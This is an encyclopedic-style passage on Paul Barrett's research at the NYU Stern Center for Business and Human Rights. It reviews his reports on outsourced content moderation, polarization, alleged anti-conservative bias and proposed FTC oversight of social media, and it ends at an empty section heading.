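# Paul Barrett's research on social media and AI accountability at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights

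## Paul Barrett's role at the center and how its technology reports were made

Paul M. Barrett is an American journalist and author who was deputy director of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a research and advocacy group inside New York University's business school, from September 2017 until about early 2025. He wrote or co-wrote most of the center's reports on social media and one on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request). His work there made three main proposals. He wanted social media companies to employ their content moderators directly instead of using contractors. He wanted Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, standing oversight of those companies. He also wanted governments to regulate the harms AI already causes, which he saw as the best preparation for any larger danger later.

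Barrett was a reporter with a law degree before he joined the center. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Who We Are*, he worked at The Wall Street Journal from 1986 to 2005, first covering the Supreme Court and later editing special projects for the front page. He then spent 12 years at Bloomberg Businessweek, where he ran an investigative team and wrote about energy, military procurement and the gun industry. Two of his four nonfiction books are about business, one on the gun maker Glock and the other on a $19 billion legal fight over oil in the rain forest. Since 2008 he has also been an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law, where he co-teaches a spring seminar called "Law, Economics, and Journalism". The seminar's title also fits his reports, which explain how an industry works and then argue for a remedy.

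Barrett probably left the post of deputy director in early 2025. Lawfare's contributor page, *Paul M. Barrett*, credits him with seven years in the job, which puts his departure between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. Government Executive's author page for Paul M. Barrett still gives his title as deputy director beside a commentary on the young staff whom President Trump and Elon Musk were sending into federal agencies, so he probably held the job into the new administration. The center advertised the position on 25 February 2025, in *Senior Research Scientist/Deputy Director* (2025), and its current profile, *Paul M. Barrett*, describes him as the former deputy director. Outdated pages at a few other organizations, including Poynter, still list him in the job.

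In April 2025, *Symposium* (Bridgeman, Hendrix and Barrett, 2025) introduced a series of essays on whether government can lawfully and usefully regulate platforms. Barrett's *Unpacking the Voice of America Litigation*, published by Just Security the same month, covers the lawsuits against the Trump administration's shutdown of the government-funded broadcaster. The center did not announce a new deputy director, the lawyer Ralph Bunche, until July 2026 (*NYU Stern CBHR Names Ralph Bunche Deputy Director*, 2026).

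### The center and its money

Michael Posner founded the center in March 2013, after serving as the Obama administration's assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labor, and still directs it. It was the first human rights center at a business school. Posner calls its approach "pro-business, high standards," meaning that it accepts that companies exist to make money, talks to them directly, and presses them to answer for the harm their operations do.

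The center's early work was about the garment industry. Weeks after Posner arrived at the school, the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 garment workers. The center went on to study how Western brands lost track of the subcontractors who sewed for them, and Barrett co-wrote a 2018 report on Bangladesh and a 2019 report on Ethiopia's garment industry. When he argued in 2020 that social media platforms had handed a central duty to outside vendors, he was raising a question about Facebook's outsourcing that his colleagues had raised with fashion brands for years.

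The center's 2023 brochure, *A Decade of Leading the Way on Business and Human Rights*, lists an annual budget of $3 million. Individuals provided half of that year's funding, foundations 30 percent, NYU Stern 15 percent and corporations 5 percent. The backers of the technology reports included Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded. Newmark, founder of the classified-ads site craigslist, also sits on the center's advisory council. The brochure does not break these figures down by program or name the corporate donors, so it does not show whether any technology company contributed.

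### The terms and the law behind the proposals

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up, which come down and which reach fewer people. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) host and rank what their users post. Software screens the posts and removes many clear violations, and users report others. Human reviewers then judge the harder cases against the company's written rules, and a user who loses may be able to appeal. Meanwhile, the ranking system favors posts likely to draw engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and time spent. A post that breaks no rule can therefore reach millions of people or almost nobody.

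American law mostly leaves these decisions to the companies. The best-known reason is Section 230, part of a 1996 statute. According to Reason (2025), it effectively shields platforms from civil liability for what other people post and protects their decisions to moderate material they find objectionable. If a user falsely accuses a neighbor of theft on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but, in nearly every case, not Facebook. If Facebook deletes the accusation, the user will usually have no case against Facebook either.

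One way plaintiffs have tried to get around Section 230's shield is to sue under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods. In *Does Product Liability Offer a Route Around Section 230?*, Cedarbaum (2026) called the March 2026 verdict in a Los Angeles state court trial over social media addiction an important step in holding the companies accountable.

Even if Congress repealed Section 230, it still could not write Facebook's rules, because the First Amendment restrains government but not private companies. Facebook may delete a false but lawful claim about vaccines, but Congress may not order it to. Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers*, describes the main progressive remedy for harmful content as encouraging or requiring platforms to act as gatekeepers, as newspapers and broadcasters once did. Encouraging platforms to do this is mostly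 harmless legally, but requiring it is a problem. *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, a 2025 symposium essay published by Just Security, argues that courts have been right to reject laws that let government set new rules for online speech.

The same obstacle faces politicians who want less moderation. Bridgeman and colleagues recount that Florida and Texas laws that sought to restrict what platforms could take down met serious constitutional challenges, as did California and New York laws that mainly sought to make companies disclose more. The challenges to the disclosure laws are awkward for Barrett, whose answer to the First Amendment was to regulate procedure and leave the content of the rules to the company. They suggest that regulating procedure, though legally safer than regulating content, still carries some constitutional risk.

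The agency he wanted to put in charge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, which allows the commission to act against a company that breaks its promises to customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is a separate agency that licenses broadcasters and regulates telecommunications. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has called for an order interpreting Section 230 more narrowly than courts have.

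### The reports

Barrett's first technology report appeared within months of his arrival. The list below covers his reports on social media and AI, with authors in title-page order.

| Date | Report | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Harmful Content* | Barrett, Wadhwa | Terrorist incitement and political disinformation |
| July 2018 | *Combating Russian Disinformation* | Barrett, Wadhwa, Baumann-Pauly | Russian interference online |
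| 2019 | *Tackling Domestic Disinformation* | Barrett | False content from American sources |
| 2019 | *Disinformation and the 2020 Election* | Barrett | Preparing platforms for the vote |
| June 2020 | *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* | Barrett | Outsourced moderators |
| September 2020 | *Regulating Social Media* | Barrett | Section 230 |
| February 2021 | *False Accusation* | Barrett, Sims | The claim that platforms censor conservatives |
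| September 2021 | *Fueling the Fire* | Barrett, Hendrix, Sims | Political polarization |
| February 2022 | *Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority* | Barrett | Federal oversight |
| June 2022 | *A Platform "Weaponized"* | Barrett, Hendrix | YouTube |
| September 2022 | *Spreading the Big Lie* | Barrett | Election denial |
| 2023 | *Gaming the System* | Rosenblat, Barrett | Extremists on gaming sites |
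| 2023 | *Safeguarding AI* | Barrett, Hendrix | Risks of generative AI |
| 2024 | *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* | Barrett, Hendrix, Richard-Carvajal | Technology and the election |
| 2024 | *"We Want You To Be A Proud Boy"* | Barrett | Political intimidation and violence |

Barrett appears to have led most of the center's technology work. His name comes first on 14 of the 15 reports, and the order is meaningful because the center does not list authors alphabetically. In the center's *Published Work* (2018), for example, Tara Wadhwa comes before Dorothée Baumann-Pauly, then the research director, on the Russian disinformation report. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who joined as a policy adviser in 2022, comes before Barrett on the gaming report.

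The center's *Publications* list also includes a report that Rosenblat wrote without Barrett, on privacy and safety in immersive virtual worlds. Another report on the list, about voter manipulation through encrypted messaging, does not appear among the publications on Barrett's profile. By 2024, then, the program was no longer mainly Barrett's work.

Justin Hendrix contributed to four reports, more than anyone except Barrett. He worked outside the center, as chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy that later co-presented the 2025 symposium. The contributors were a fairly small group, and some of them published one another's work.

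### How he worked

For each report, Barrett usually interviewed people who knew the industry, read the existing research, set out the problem and closed with separate recommendations for companies and for government. The center says it first pressed the industry to regulate itself, then added proposals for government intervention once it became clear that companies were not doing enough. The 2022 paper on the FTC is its leading example.

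Interviews are a good way to find out how an arrangement works, such as who employs a moderator, what training that person gets and where a complaint goes. But they don't reliably show how common a problem is, because people who agree to talk are not a random sample, and former employees with grievances have more reason to talk than contented ones. Reading the existing research helps somewhat, but a review depends on the quality of the studies in it, and when those studies conflict, the reviewer has to choose which to trust.

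Neither technique can separate a platform's effect on its users from the effects of cable television or party politics. Doing that requires an experiment or data that the companies mostly do not share.

Barrett's main claims about social media were usually judgments, often well-informed, about what other people's evidence showed overall. They seldom rested on original measurements like those in the center's garment research. In Bangladesh, the center's researchers combined government and industry databases with fieldwork in Dhaka and documented more than 7,000 factories, far more than the industry had estimated. Others could, in principle, check that figure by counting the factories themselves.

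The center also published the reports itself and then campaigned for their recommendations. According to its 2025 job advertisement, the deputy director oversees both the research agenda and the "engagement and advocacy" that follows publication. This isn't improper, and many think tanks work the same way, but it makes each report closer to a lawyer's brief than to a scientific paper. The evidence therefore needs checking against work by people who aren't promoting a recommendation.

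### Reaching lawmakers and the public

Barrett knew how to get a report into the news. In November 2017, two months into the job, he published an opinion article in Bloomberg Businessweek urging internet companies to be more open about how they dealt with lies and terrorist material. The next month, according to the center's *News Archive* (2018), he praised Google in The Washington Post for planning to hire more human moderators and asked for similar resources against political disinformation. CNBC covered the 2020 report on moderators. Reporters at Politico and the Post asked him to comment on disinformation and on Facebook's turn toward private groups. Just Security's author page for Paul M. Barrett lists 15 articles. He also gave guest lectures to undergraduate business and MBA classes at NYU.

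The center approached government more quietly. According to its 2023 brochure, it kept in regular contact with congressional staff, offered its views to regulators at agencies including the FTC, and advocated directly with the major platforms, some of which had privately asked for advice on human rights. The center also filed two amicus briefs, in which an outsider advises a court on a case, with the Supreme Court. The brochure doesn't mention any testimony to Congress by Barrett or anyone else at the center. Barrett also didn't speak for the center at every public event. NYU Law listed Posner as a panelist at a March 2025 forum on social media regulation that the center hosted with Just Security.

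The brochure supports its claim that the technology findings "had impact" by citing coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post, The New Yorker and on National Public Radio, and the contacts with companies and officials. The coverage and contacts show that influential people read the work, but the brochure names no platform that changed a rule because of it and no bill that adopted one of its proposals.

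## The call for platforms to employ their own moderators, and the evidence that platforms cause harm

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, Barrett (2020) begins his argument that platforms should employ their own moderators by describing the job. He used Facebook as his case study because it was the largest platform and answered more of his questions than YouTube or Twitter did. Facebook still would not let him visit a moderation site or tell him what share of its moderators worked for contractors.

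### How Facebook handled a flagged post

In 2020, Facebook's users and software together flagged more than three million items a day for review. Of the content that Facebook acted on, the software caught 99 percent of the violent and graphic material before any user reported it, but less than 16 percent of the bullying.

Facebook sent each flagged post to one of more than 20 sites, run by contractors such as Accenture, Genpact and CPL Resources. A moderator checked it against Facebook's published rules, the Community Standards, and clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing". Marking a post "disturbing" left it up behind a warning. Facebook was also setting up an Oversight Board of outside experts to hear a small selection of users' appeals.

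Posts that looked false went to fact-checkers instead. Facebook paid more than 60 outside organizations for this work. If one of them found a post untrue, Facebook labeled it false and showed it to fewer people, but removed it only if it threatened physical harm or interfered with voting or the census. In 2019 an activist doctored a video to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, sound drunk. Fact-checkers rated it false, Facebook ranked it lower, and it still drew millions of views. The fact-checkers also had far more material than they could handle. PolitiFact looked through 2,000 to 3,000 Facebook posts a day and completed 20 to 25 checks a week.

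About 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, most of them working for contractors. Another 10,000 or so covered YouTube and other Google products, and Twitter had about 1,500. Christopher Gray, who moderated for CPL in Dublin, said he had 30 to 60 seconds for each item and got through 600 to 800 in a shift, although Facebook says its contractors do not enforce quotas. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators were wrong more than one time in ten. Barrett applied that rate to three million items a day and calculated 300,000 daily mistakes.

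### Why Barrett blamed outsourcing

Facebook's first moderators were employees. Around 2009, a team of 12 worked from a single page of rules, which one member remembered as an instruction to delete "things like Hitler and naked people." By 2010 the team could not keep up, and Facebook turned to contractors because they cost less and could hire quickly. In *A call to end outsourced content moderation for social media platforms*, Barrett told Axios that using contractors amounted to "an outsourcing of responsibility for the safety of major social media platforms."

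Barrett argued that contractors tended not to provide the medical care that moderation calls for. He did not claim that outsourcing itself causes the trauma, which could afflict anyone who watches disturbing material all day. Gray started at €12.98 an hour, reviewing pornography, and later moved to a queue that included executions and the torture of animals. He sued CPL and Facebook in 2019, citing a doctor's diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). His health insurance from CPL excluded mental health care, and he described the company's wellness program as yoga, breathing exercises and finger painting. Full-time staff at Facebook's headquarters had free on-site therapy and psychiatry.

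He also thought that outsourcing led to worse decisions. Contractors' quality auditors second-guessed individual rulings, and moderators who fell below an accuracy target could lose their jobs, so they contested the errors marked against them. A former moderator at a Tampa site run by the contractor Cognizant said these disputes led to shouting and occasionally a fist fight. Her colleague Clifford Jeudy estimated that he got two-thirds of his supposed errors reversed, which would mean the accuracy scores were unreliable.

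The worst failures were abroad. Facebook had only a few Burmese-speaking moderators, all working for contractors outside Myanmar, when the country's military drove out the Rohingya Muslim minority. As many as 10,000 people died and more than 700,000 fled. United Nations investigators said Facebook had played a "determining role." In Sri Lanka, activists alerted the company to posts calling for the murder of Muslims, but it replied that the posts broke no rules. In the Indian state of Assam, the campaign group Avaaz reported 213 clear examples of hate speech, and Facebook removed 96 of them.

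### The eight recommendations and the replies

Barrett asked Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to do the following:

1. Employ moderators directly, with suitable pay and benefits, wherever in the world they work.
2. Double their number. At Facebook that meant 30,000 people, who would have more time for hard cases and could rotate away from the worst material.
3. Appoint a senior "content overseer," perhaps from the news business, who reports to one of the company's top two executives.
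4. Hire more moderators who know the languages of at-risk countries, and open an office in every country where people can use the service.
5. Provide on-site psychiatric care, and health coverage that continues after a moderator leaves.
6. Pay for academic research into the health risks, including how much disturbing material a person can safely watch.
7. Explore narrow regulation of the "prevalence" of harmful content, meaning how often users still see it after moderation. Facebook had suggested this itself.
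8. Pay for much more fact-checking, but leave it to independent organizations.

The fourth item has a drawback, since a government that wants posts removed can threaten a company's local staff. Most of the others mainly require money, and Barrett did not estimate their cost. As a rough illustration, 30,000 employees at $100,000 each would cost $3 billion a year, before subtracting what Facebook already paid its contractors. Facebook made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, so it could have afforded the change, though its profit would have fallen noticeably.

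Facebook thanked its moderators but did not address the recommendations, according to Digital Trends' *Study: Facebook Is Skimping on Moderation*. YouTube cited its 10,000 reviewers and a five-hour daily limit on viewing, while Twitter cited its investment in staff and machine learning. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president in charge of outsourced operations, gave the fullest defense in an interview with Barrett. He said contractors let the company cover dozens of languages around the clock and move people quickly in a crisis, as they had during unrest in Hong Kong and Iran.

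In *It's Time to Grant Content Moderators Full Employment*, published in Bloomberg Businessweek, Barrett replied that Facebook could get all of these advantages from its own employees around the world. That seems right for language coverage. Flexibility is harder to achieve with employees, because a company that hires 500 people for a crisis has to keep or dismiss them afterward, and avoiding that problem was one reason for using contractors. Barrett himself called the proposal "a very ambitious ask" in an interview with VentureBeat.

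### The $52 million settlement

A month before the report appeared, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action that its American moderators had brought in 2018. It admitted no wrongdoing. The lead plaintiff, Selena Scola, said touching a computer mouse could set off her PTSD symptoms, WVXU (2020) reported.

A California judge gave final approval to Facebook's $52 million settlement with its content moderators in July 2021. The class included more than 14,000 people in four states, according to the plaintiffs' announcement, PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021). Each would receive at least $1,000. Those with a diagnosis could get more for treatment, and some could receive further damages of up to $50,000 if enough money remained in the fund. The lawyers' share was $15.6 million, according to Law360's *Attys To Get $15.6M In Facebook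 Moderators' $52M PTSD Deal*. That left an average of about $2,600 per person, enough for only limited psychiatric care.

The workplace terms may have mattered more. Facebook had to require its American contractors to offer sessions with licensed mental health counselors, and it had to improve the tools that make disturbing images easier to bear. A similar suit against YouTube settled for about $4.3 million and changes to working conditions, and another against TikTok followed in 2022, as one of the moderators' lawyers recounts in Williams, *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*.

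The settlement supports Barrett's account of the harm but complicates his proposed remedy of direct employment, because Facebook could require better care from its contractors without employing moderators itself. If the contractors comply, much of the health argument for direct employment no longer applies. Barrett responded that direct employment is a surer way to get moderators the care they need, and the years in which Facebook left that care to contractors give his view some support.

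### Outsourcing, low spending or sheer scale

Barrett showed convincingly that outsourced moderation at Facebook was often bad, but he had much less evidence that outsourcing was the reason. To separate the effect of outsourcing from that of low spending, he would have needed to compare employees and contract workers who reviewed similar posts with similar workloads and support, and Facebook did not give him the access to do so.

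The report comes closest to comparing direct employment with outsourcing in its account of Valera Zaicev, who moderated posts from the former Soviet republics. In his first year he worked in Facebook's own Dublin building, reviewed 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook's regional experts for advice. Then he moved to a building run by CPL, where his target rose to 350 and his supervisors did not know the local slurs or terrorist groups. He said the quality of the work fell. Barrett presents the first year as a glimpse of direct employment, but Zaicev worked for CPL the whole time. The move changed his workload and his access to people who knew the subject, and Facebook could have fixed both while keeping the contractor.

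Myanmar raises the same difficulty. Facebook improved its coverage there by adding more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, still using contractors. Its earlier failure seems to have been mainly a decision to expand in the country without paying for enough moderation. Local groups had warned the company, and employing its few moderators directly would not have made it act on those warnings.

Scale explains part of the error rate too. At Facebook's volume, even one mistake in a hundred decisions would mean 30,000 mistakes a day. Outsourcing also helped the company hire moderators. It had one for every million users in 2013 and one for every 160,000 in 2020.

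Of the five former Facebook moderators Barrett quotes at length, two were suing over the work, two more were considering it, and two had lost their jobs over accuracy scores. These grievances could have biased their accounts, but the accounts are consistent with each other and with reporting by The Verge and Bloomberg, so there is little reason to think the moderators made them up.

A more modest version of Barrett's claim holds up well. Outsourcing makes it easy for a company to spend too little on moderation and to avoid hearing about the results, because the people who see the damage work for another company. Direct employment would probably help, though doubling the number of moderators and lowering their daily targets would probably help more. Barrett later wanted the FTC to examine moderators' working arrangements, which could at least have produced the missing comparison.

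### Do platforms make Americans more hostile to each other?

In *Fueling the Fire*, Barrett, Hendrix and Sims (2021) concluded that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube intensify American political polarization, though they did not start it and are not its main cause. They again asked the companies to double the number of moderators and employ them directly.

They focused mostly on affective polarization, which means hating the other side rather than disagreeing with it. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Americans' average rating of the opposing party fell from 48 in the 1970s to 20 in 2020. Much of that decline came before social media existed.

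Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 50 studies and interviewed more than 40 people. In the strongest experiment they describe, which involved 2,743 Facebook users, researchers paid some to stay off the site for a month before the 2018 midterm elections while a control group stayed on. Those who left became less polarized in their views on policy. Their hostility to the other party did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment did not confirm the report's main claim about partisan hatred.

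Other evidence was mixed. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization grew most among Americans over 65, who used the internet least. A comparison of nine democracies over four decades found that hostility between parties had risen in four and fallen in five, though all of them had the internet. The economist Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on both studies and on the Facebook experiment, told Barrett and his co-authors that social media was not the main reason for the long-term rise but that evidence since 2016 suggested it "can cause polarization."

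In an experiment with 1,220 Twitter users, researchers paid some of them to follow an account that reposted opposing political views. The Republicans who did so became more conservative. A study of more than 300,000 YouTube users found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos.

Barrett and his colleagues also relied on Facebook's own conduct. An internal presentation from 2018, obtained by The Wall Street Journal, said the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to reliable news publishers. Barrett and his colleagues reasoned that the company would not try to reduce polarizing features that did not exist. Their reasoning is suggestive, but a company under attack from Congress might make the same changes to protect its reputation. Facebook told them it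 acted out of responsibility to its users, without definitive evidence of harm.

### The later experiments

When the report came out, a group of academics was already working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, on experiments around the 2020 election. The group included Gentzkow and the political scientist Jaime Settle, whose book *Frenemies* the report cited as evidence against Facebook.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, randomly assigned 23,377 consenting users to a treatment or control group. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of content from friends, pages and groups that shared the politics of users in the treatment group. Such content fell to 36 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts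 from repeat spreaders of misinformation. Yet none of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic ranking. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that neither this change nor a third experiment, which removed reshared posts, altered political attitudes.

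*New Evidence Shows Blaming Social Media for Political Polarization Is Misguided* (2023), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cited the results as a reason not to regulate algorithms. That goes too far, because the volunteers had used Facebook for years before the experiments, and a few months with a different feed cannot undo whatever those years did. Everyone around them also still had the old feed. The experiments do count against the simpler claim, common in 2021, that an echo chamber or a ranking formula steadily makes its users angrier.

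A later experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), gave more support to Barrett's position. The researchers reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers as the posts loaded, which did not require the platform's permission, for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed participants more or fewer of them. Seeing more of these posts made participants' feelings toward the other party about two points colder on a 100-point thermometer, and seeing fewer made them about two points warmer.

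Two points is about how much Americans have cooled every three years, on average, since the 1970s. The study appeared in *Science* in November 2025. In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) called it some of the clearest evidence so far that platform design can drive political hostility.

Piccardi and colleagues' result also conflicts less with the Meta results than it seems to. If people's thermometer answers have a standard deviation of around 20 points, 0.12 standard deviations is about 2.4 points, so Nyhan and colleagues could have missed an effect of this size. The treatments also differed, since Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas the Meta team targeted posts from political allies, most of which had nothing to do with politics.

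The X experiment shows that hostile posts make people more hostile over ten days, and that a company could reduce the effect by ranking those posts lower. It doesn't show whether the ordinary feed leaves Americans angrier than they would be without it, or for how long, so it still doesn't prove that platforms intensify polarization overall. Barrett's cautiously worded claim that platforms are an aggravating factor and not the main cause remains plausible, though in his report he was more confident than the evidence available in 2021 justified.

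In September 2024, Barrett argued in "We Want You To Be A Proud Boy" that social media also facilitates political intimidation and violence. The null results on polarization from 2020 do not refute this claim, because a group can use Facebook to recruit members or plan an attack even if the platform doesn't change the average user's opinions.

### Do platforms censor conservatives?

In *False Accusation* (2021), Barrett and Sims disputed the opposite complaint, that platforms remove too much and unfairly target the political right. They called it "a form of disinformation." The report came out weeks after Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump over the attack on the Capitol. Barrett and Sims considered the suspensions a reasonable response to repeated rule-breaking.

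Most of their data measured popularity. In the two months before the 2020 election, Trump's Facebook page drew 87 percent of the 307 million likes, comments and shares for the two presidential candidates. Over most of that year, Fox News, Breitbart and The Daily Caller together got 839 million interactions on Facebook, slightly more than the seven mainstream outlets in the top ten combined. On YouTube, left-wing channels had more views, 19 billion to 16 billion, but right-wing channels had slightly more hours watched.

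These figures rule out the more extreme versions of the charge, since a company trying to silence conservatives would not have let Trump dominate Facebook in the middle of a campaign. But they can't show that moderators treated both sides alike, because a page can lose reach unfairly and still be popular. The right test would compare how often a platform punishes people of different politics for similar violations. Barrett and Sims acknowledged that no study had definitively assessed the bias claim and that Twitter did not release enough data to determine whom it suspended.

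The law professor Jonathan Turley used that admission to criticize the report. In *The NYU Study* (2021), he called it "largely conclusory" and complained that reporters treated it as proof. Other conservatives objected to its funding from Craig Newmark. One author stood by the findings in Mediaite's *NYU Responds to Conservative Uproar Over Report*. USA Today (2021) reported that platforms amplify conservative voices, and its article went into the record of a House hearing that month.

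Turley was right about the word "disinformation". Lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, let alone deliberately deceptive. Those who allege a systematic policy still have to prove it, and they had not done so. Some of the evidence even suggested the opposite. The Journal reported that Facebook executives shelved changes meant to reduce divisiveness partly because they feared the changes would hurt conservatives most.

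That episode also suggests how both sides could be partly right. If right-wing pages post more of what a rule forbids, as Barrett and Sims believed, even-handed enforcement will punish them more often, and it will look like bias to the people punished. Barrett and Sims wanted platforms to explain each sanction and give researchers detailed enforcement data, which is the sensible way to settle the argument.

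### What the companies did

Facebook kept its contractors after the 2020 report, and in January 2025 Meta moved further from Barrett's recommendations. It announced that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. It also said it would scan automatically only for illegal and severe violations and wait for users to report lesser ones.

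For American users, this removed fact-checkers from the process Barrett had described. It also returned much of the work of finding bad posts to users. Zuckerberg had admitted in 2017 that relying on user reports often failed, and by early 2020 Facebook's software was finding almost 89 percent of the hate speech the company acted on before anyone reported it. Where Meta now waits for a report, a post that nobody reports may never reach a moderator, whether that moderator works for Meta or for a contractor.

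## The case for giving the Federal Trade Commission oversight of social media

Facebook could turn down Barrett's recommendations on moderators because no law required it to moderate well. In *Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies* (2022), Barrett and Lily Warnke, a former fellow at the center, asked Congress to require large platforms to keep the promises in their published rules.

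The two pointed out that the FCC oversees broadcasters and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees stock markets, while no federal agency watched social media continuously. The FTC had punished platforms before, but its 2019 settlements with Facebook and Google were one-off privacy cases. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for deceiving users about the privacy of their data, and Google agreed to pay $170 million over data that YouTube had collected from children.

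### How the law would work

Section 5 has separate tests for unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement, omission or act that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

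Barrett and Warnke wanted Congress to decide in advance how these tests apply to moderation. A large platform would commit an unfair practice if it lacked a "procedurally adequate" system, which they defined as clear rules, enforcement that carries them out, and a way for users to appeal. It would commit a deceptive practice if it failed to disclose key facts about how it ranks, recommends and removes posts.

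Congress would also have to broaden the definition of injury, because the FTC has traditionally looked for lost money or physical harm. Barrett and Warnke wanted the definition to include users' unwelcome exposure to harmful content, including psychological trauma and damage to elections. They argued that users could avoid such exposure only by leaving social media. It didn't matter to them that the service is free, since users give their attention and personal data in exchange.

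Barrett told Hendrix (2022), in *The FTC and Social Media Regulation*, that the FTC could in theory try some of this under existing law. He thought the agency was very unlikely to do anything broad without new legislation, because years of tight budgets and court defeats had weakened it. The white paper therefore called for a new digital bureau inside the FTC and about $500 million a year in extra funding. A bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, proposed a similar budget and a staff of 500. Barrett said the resemblance was a coincidence.

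The bureau could bring cases before the FTC or ask a federal court for an injunction and penalties. Congress would have to restore some of the FTC's power to collect money in court, which the Supreme Court had cut back in April 2021. The law would apply only to large platforms, defined by their monthly users, revenue and workforce, so that compliance costs would not ruin small competitors. It would cover messaging services such as WhatsApp but leave out search engines and online marketplaces.

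Some of the required disclosures would go to the public and others only to regulators and approved researchers, to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Voluntary data sharing by platforms had worked badly. Meta gave one group of academics a large dataset and then announced that the data contained significant errors. In 2021 it cut off the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying misinformation in political ads on Facebook.

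The law would forbid the FTC to write a platform's rules or decide whether a particular post should stay up. It would also change Section 230 so that platforms could no longer use it as a defense against FTC enforcement, and so that private plaintiffs could sue over a few categories of content, such as material connected to terrorism or stalking, if the platform's algorithm had amplified it. Barrett called the Section 230 changes "an adjunct" to the main proposal, because lawsuits do not provide systematic oversight.

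### Facebook's 95 percent

The paper's best example is a Facebook statistic about hate speech. The company said that, of the hateful content it removed, its automated filters caught more than 95 percent before any user or moderator noticed it. In internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, the company's analysts estimated that it might act on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the site.

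Both figures can be true. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40. If its filters found 38 of those 40 first, Facebook can report a rate of 95 percent while 960 hateful posts stay up.

The statistic is literally accurate, so to prove it deceptive the FTC would have to show that a reasonable user would take it to mean that Facebook removes most hate speech. Many people probably would. Proving that the claim was material would be harder, since someone who joined to see photographs of grandchildren might have joined anyway. Barrett's proposed statute would largely avoid this problem. If Congress required platforms to disclose how much forbidden content they miss, omitting that figure would itself be a violation.

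The unfairness test is harder to apply. The injury from the 960 remaining posts depends on whether almost nobody saw them or the ranking system pushed them to millions, and the leaked percentage does not show which happened. A user can block an abusive account, but usually only after seeing the abuse. A filter set to remove more hate speech will also remove more innocent posts, a drawback Barrett and Warnke did not weigh when they discussed the benefits side of the test.

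They also did not say what removal rate would be adequate. A rate of 5 percent looks like a broken promise, but 60 percent might be good in a language with few trained moderators. The FTC would have to set a minimum rate, and platforms would want to know it before hiring anyone.

### The hotel chain that lost its customers' card numbers

Barrett and Warnke modeled their proposal on the FTC's data-security cases. Since 2000, the agency has brought dozens of these cases against companies that promised to protect customers' information and did not. In the leading case, the FTC sued the Wyndham hotel chain over breaches that led to millions of dollars in fraudulent card charges. Wyndham argued that weak security was not an "unfair" practice, but in 2015 a federal appeals court disagreed and let the case proceed. The court reasoned that a company acts inequitably when it attracts customers with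 a privacy policy, spends too little to honor it, exposes them to financial loss and keeps the profits. Wyndham settled and agreed to run a comprehensive security program.

The same reasoning describes Facebook fairly well if "privacy policy" is replaced with "rules against hate speech". Another case suggests that the FTC can already police false claims about moderation without a new statute. The agency obtained an order against NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app, that will stop what the FTC called "Deceptive Claims Around AI Content Moderation" and ban the company from offering such apps to minors.

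But Wyndham's customers lost money, and everyone agreed that the theft of their card numbers was wrong. Facebook's users disagree about which posts are hateful, and few could put a dollar value on the harm of seeing one. Sullum (2025) pointed out in *The FTC's Probe Into 'Potentially Illegal' Content Moderation Is a Blatant Assault* that the FTC itself says substantial injury involves monetary harm in most cases. Congress could widen the definition, as Barrett proposed, but it could not change the fact that the First Amendment protects decisions about what to publish and not decisions about how to secure a hotel's computers.

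### What the Supreme Court left open

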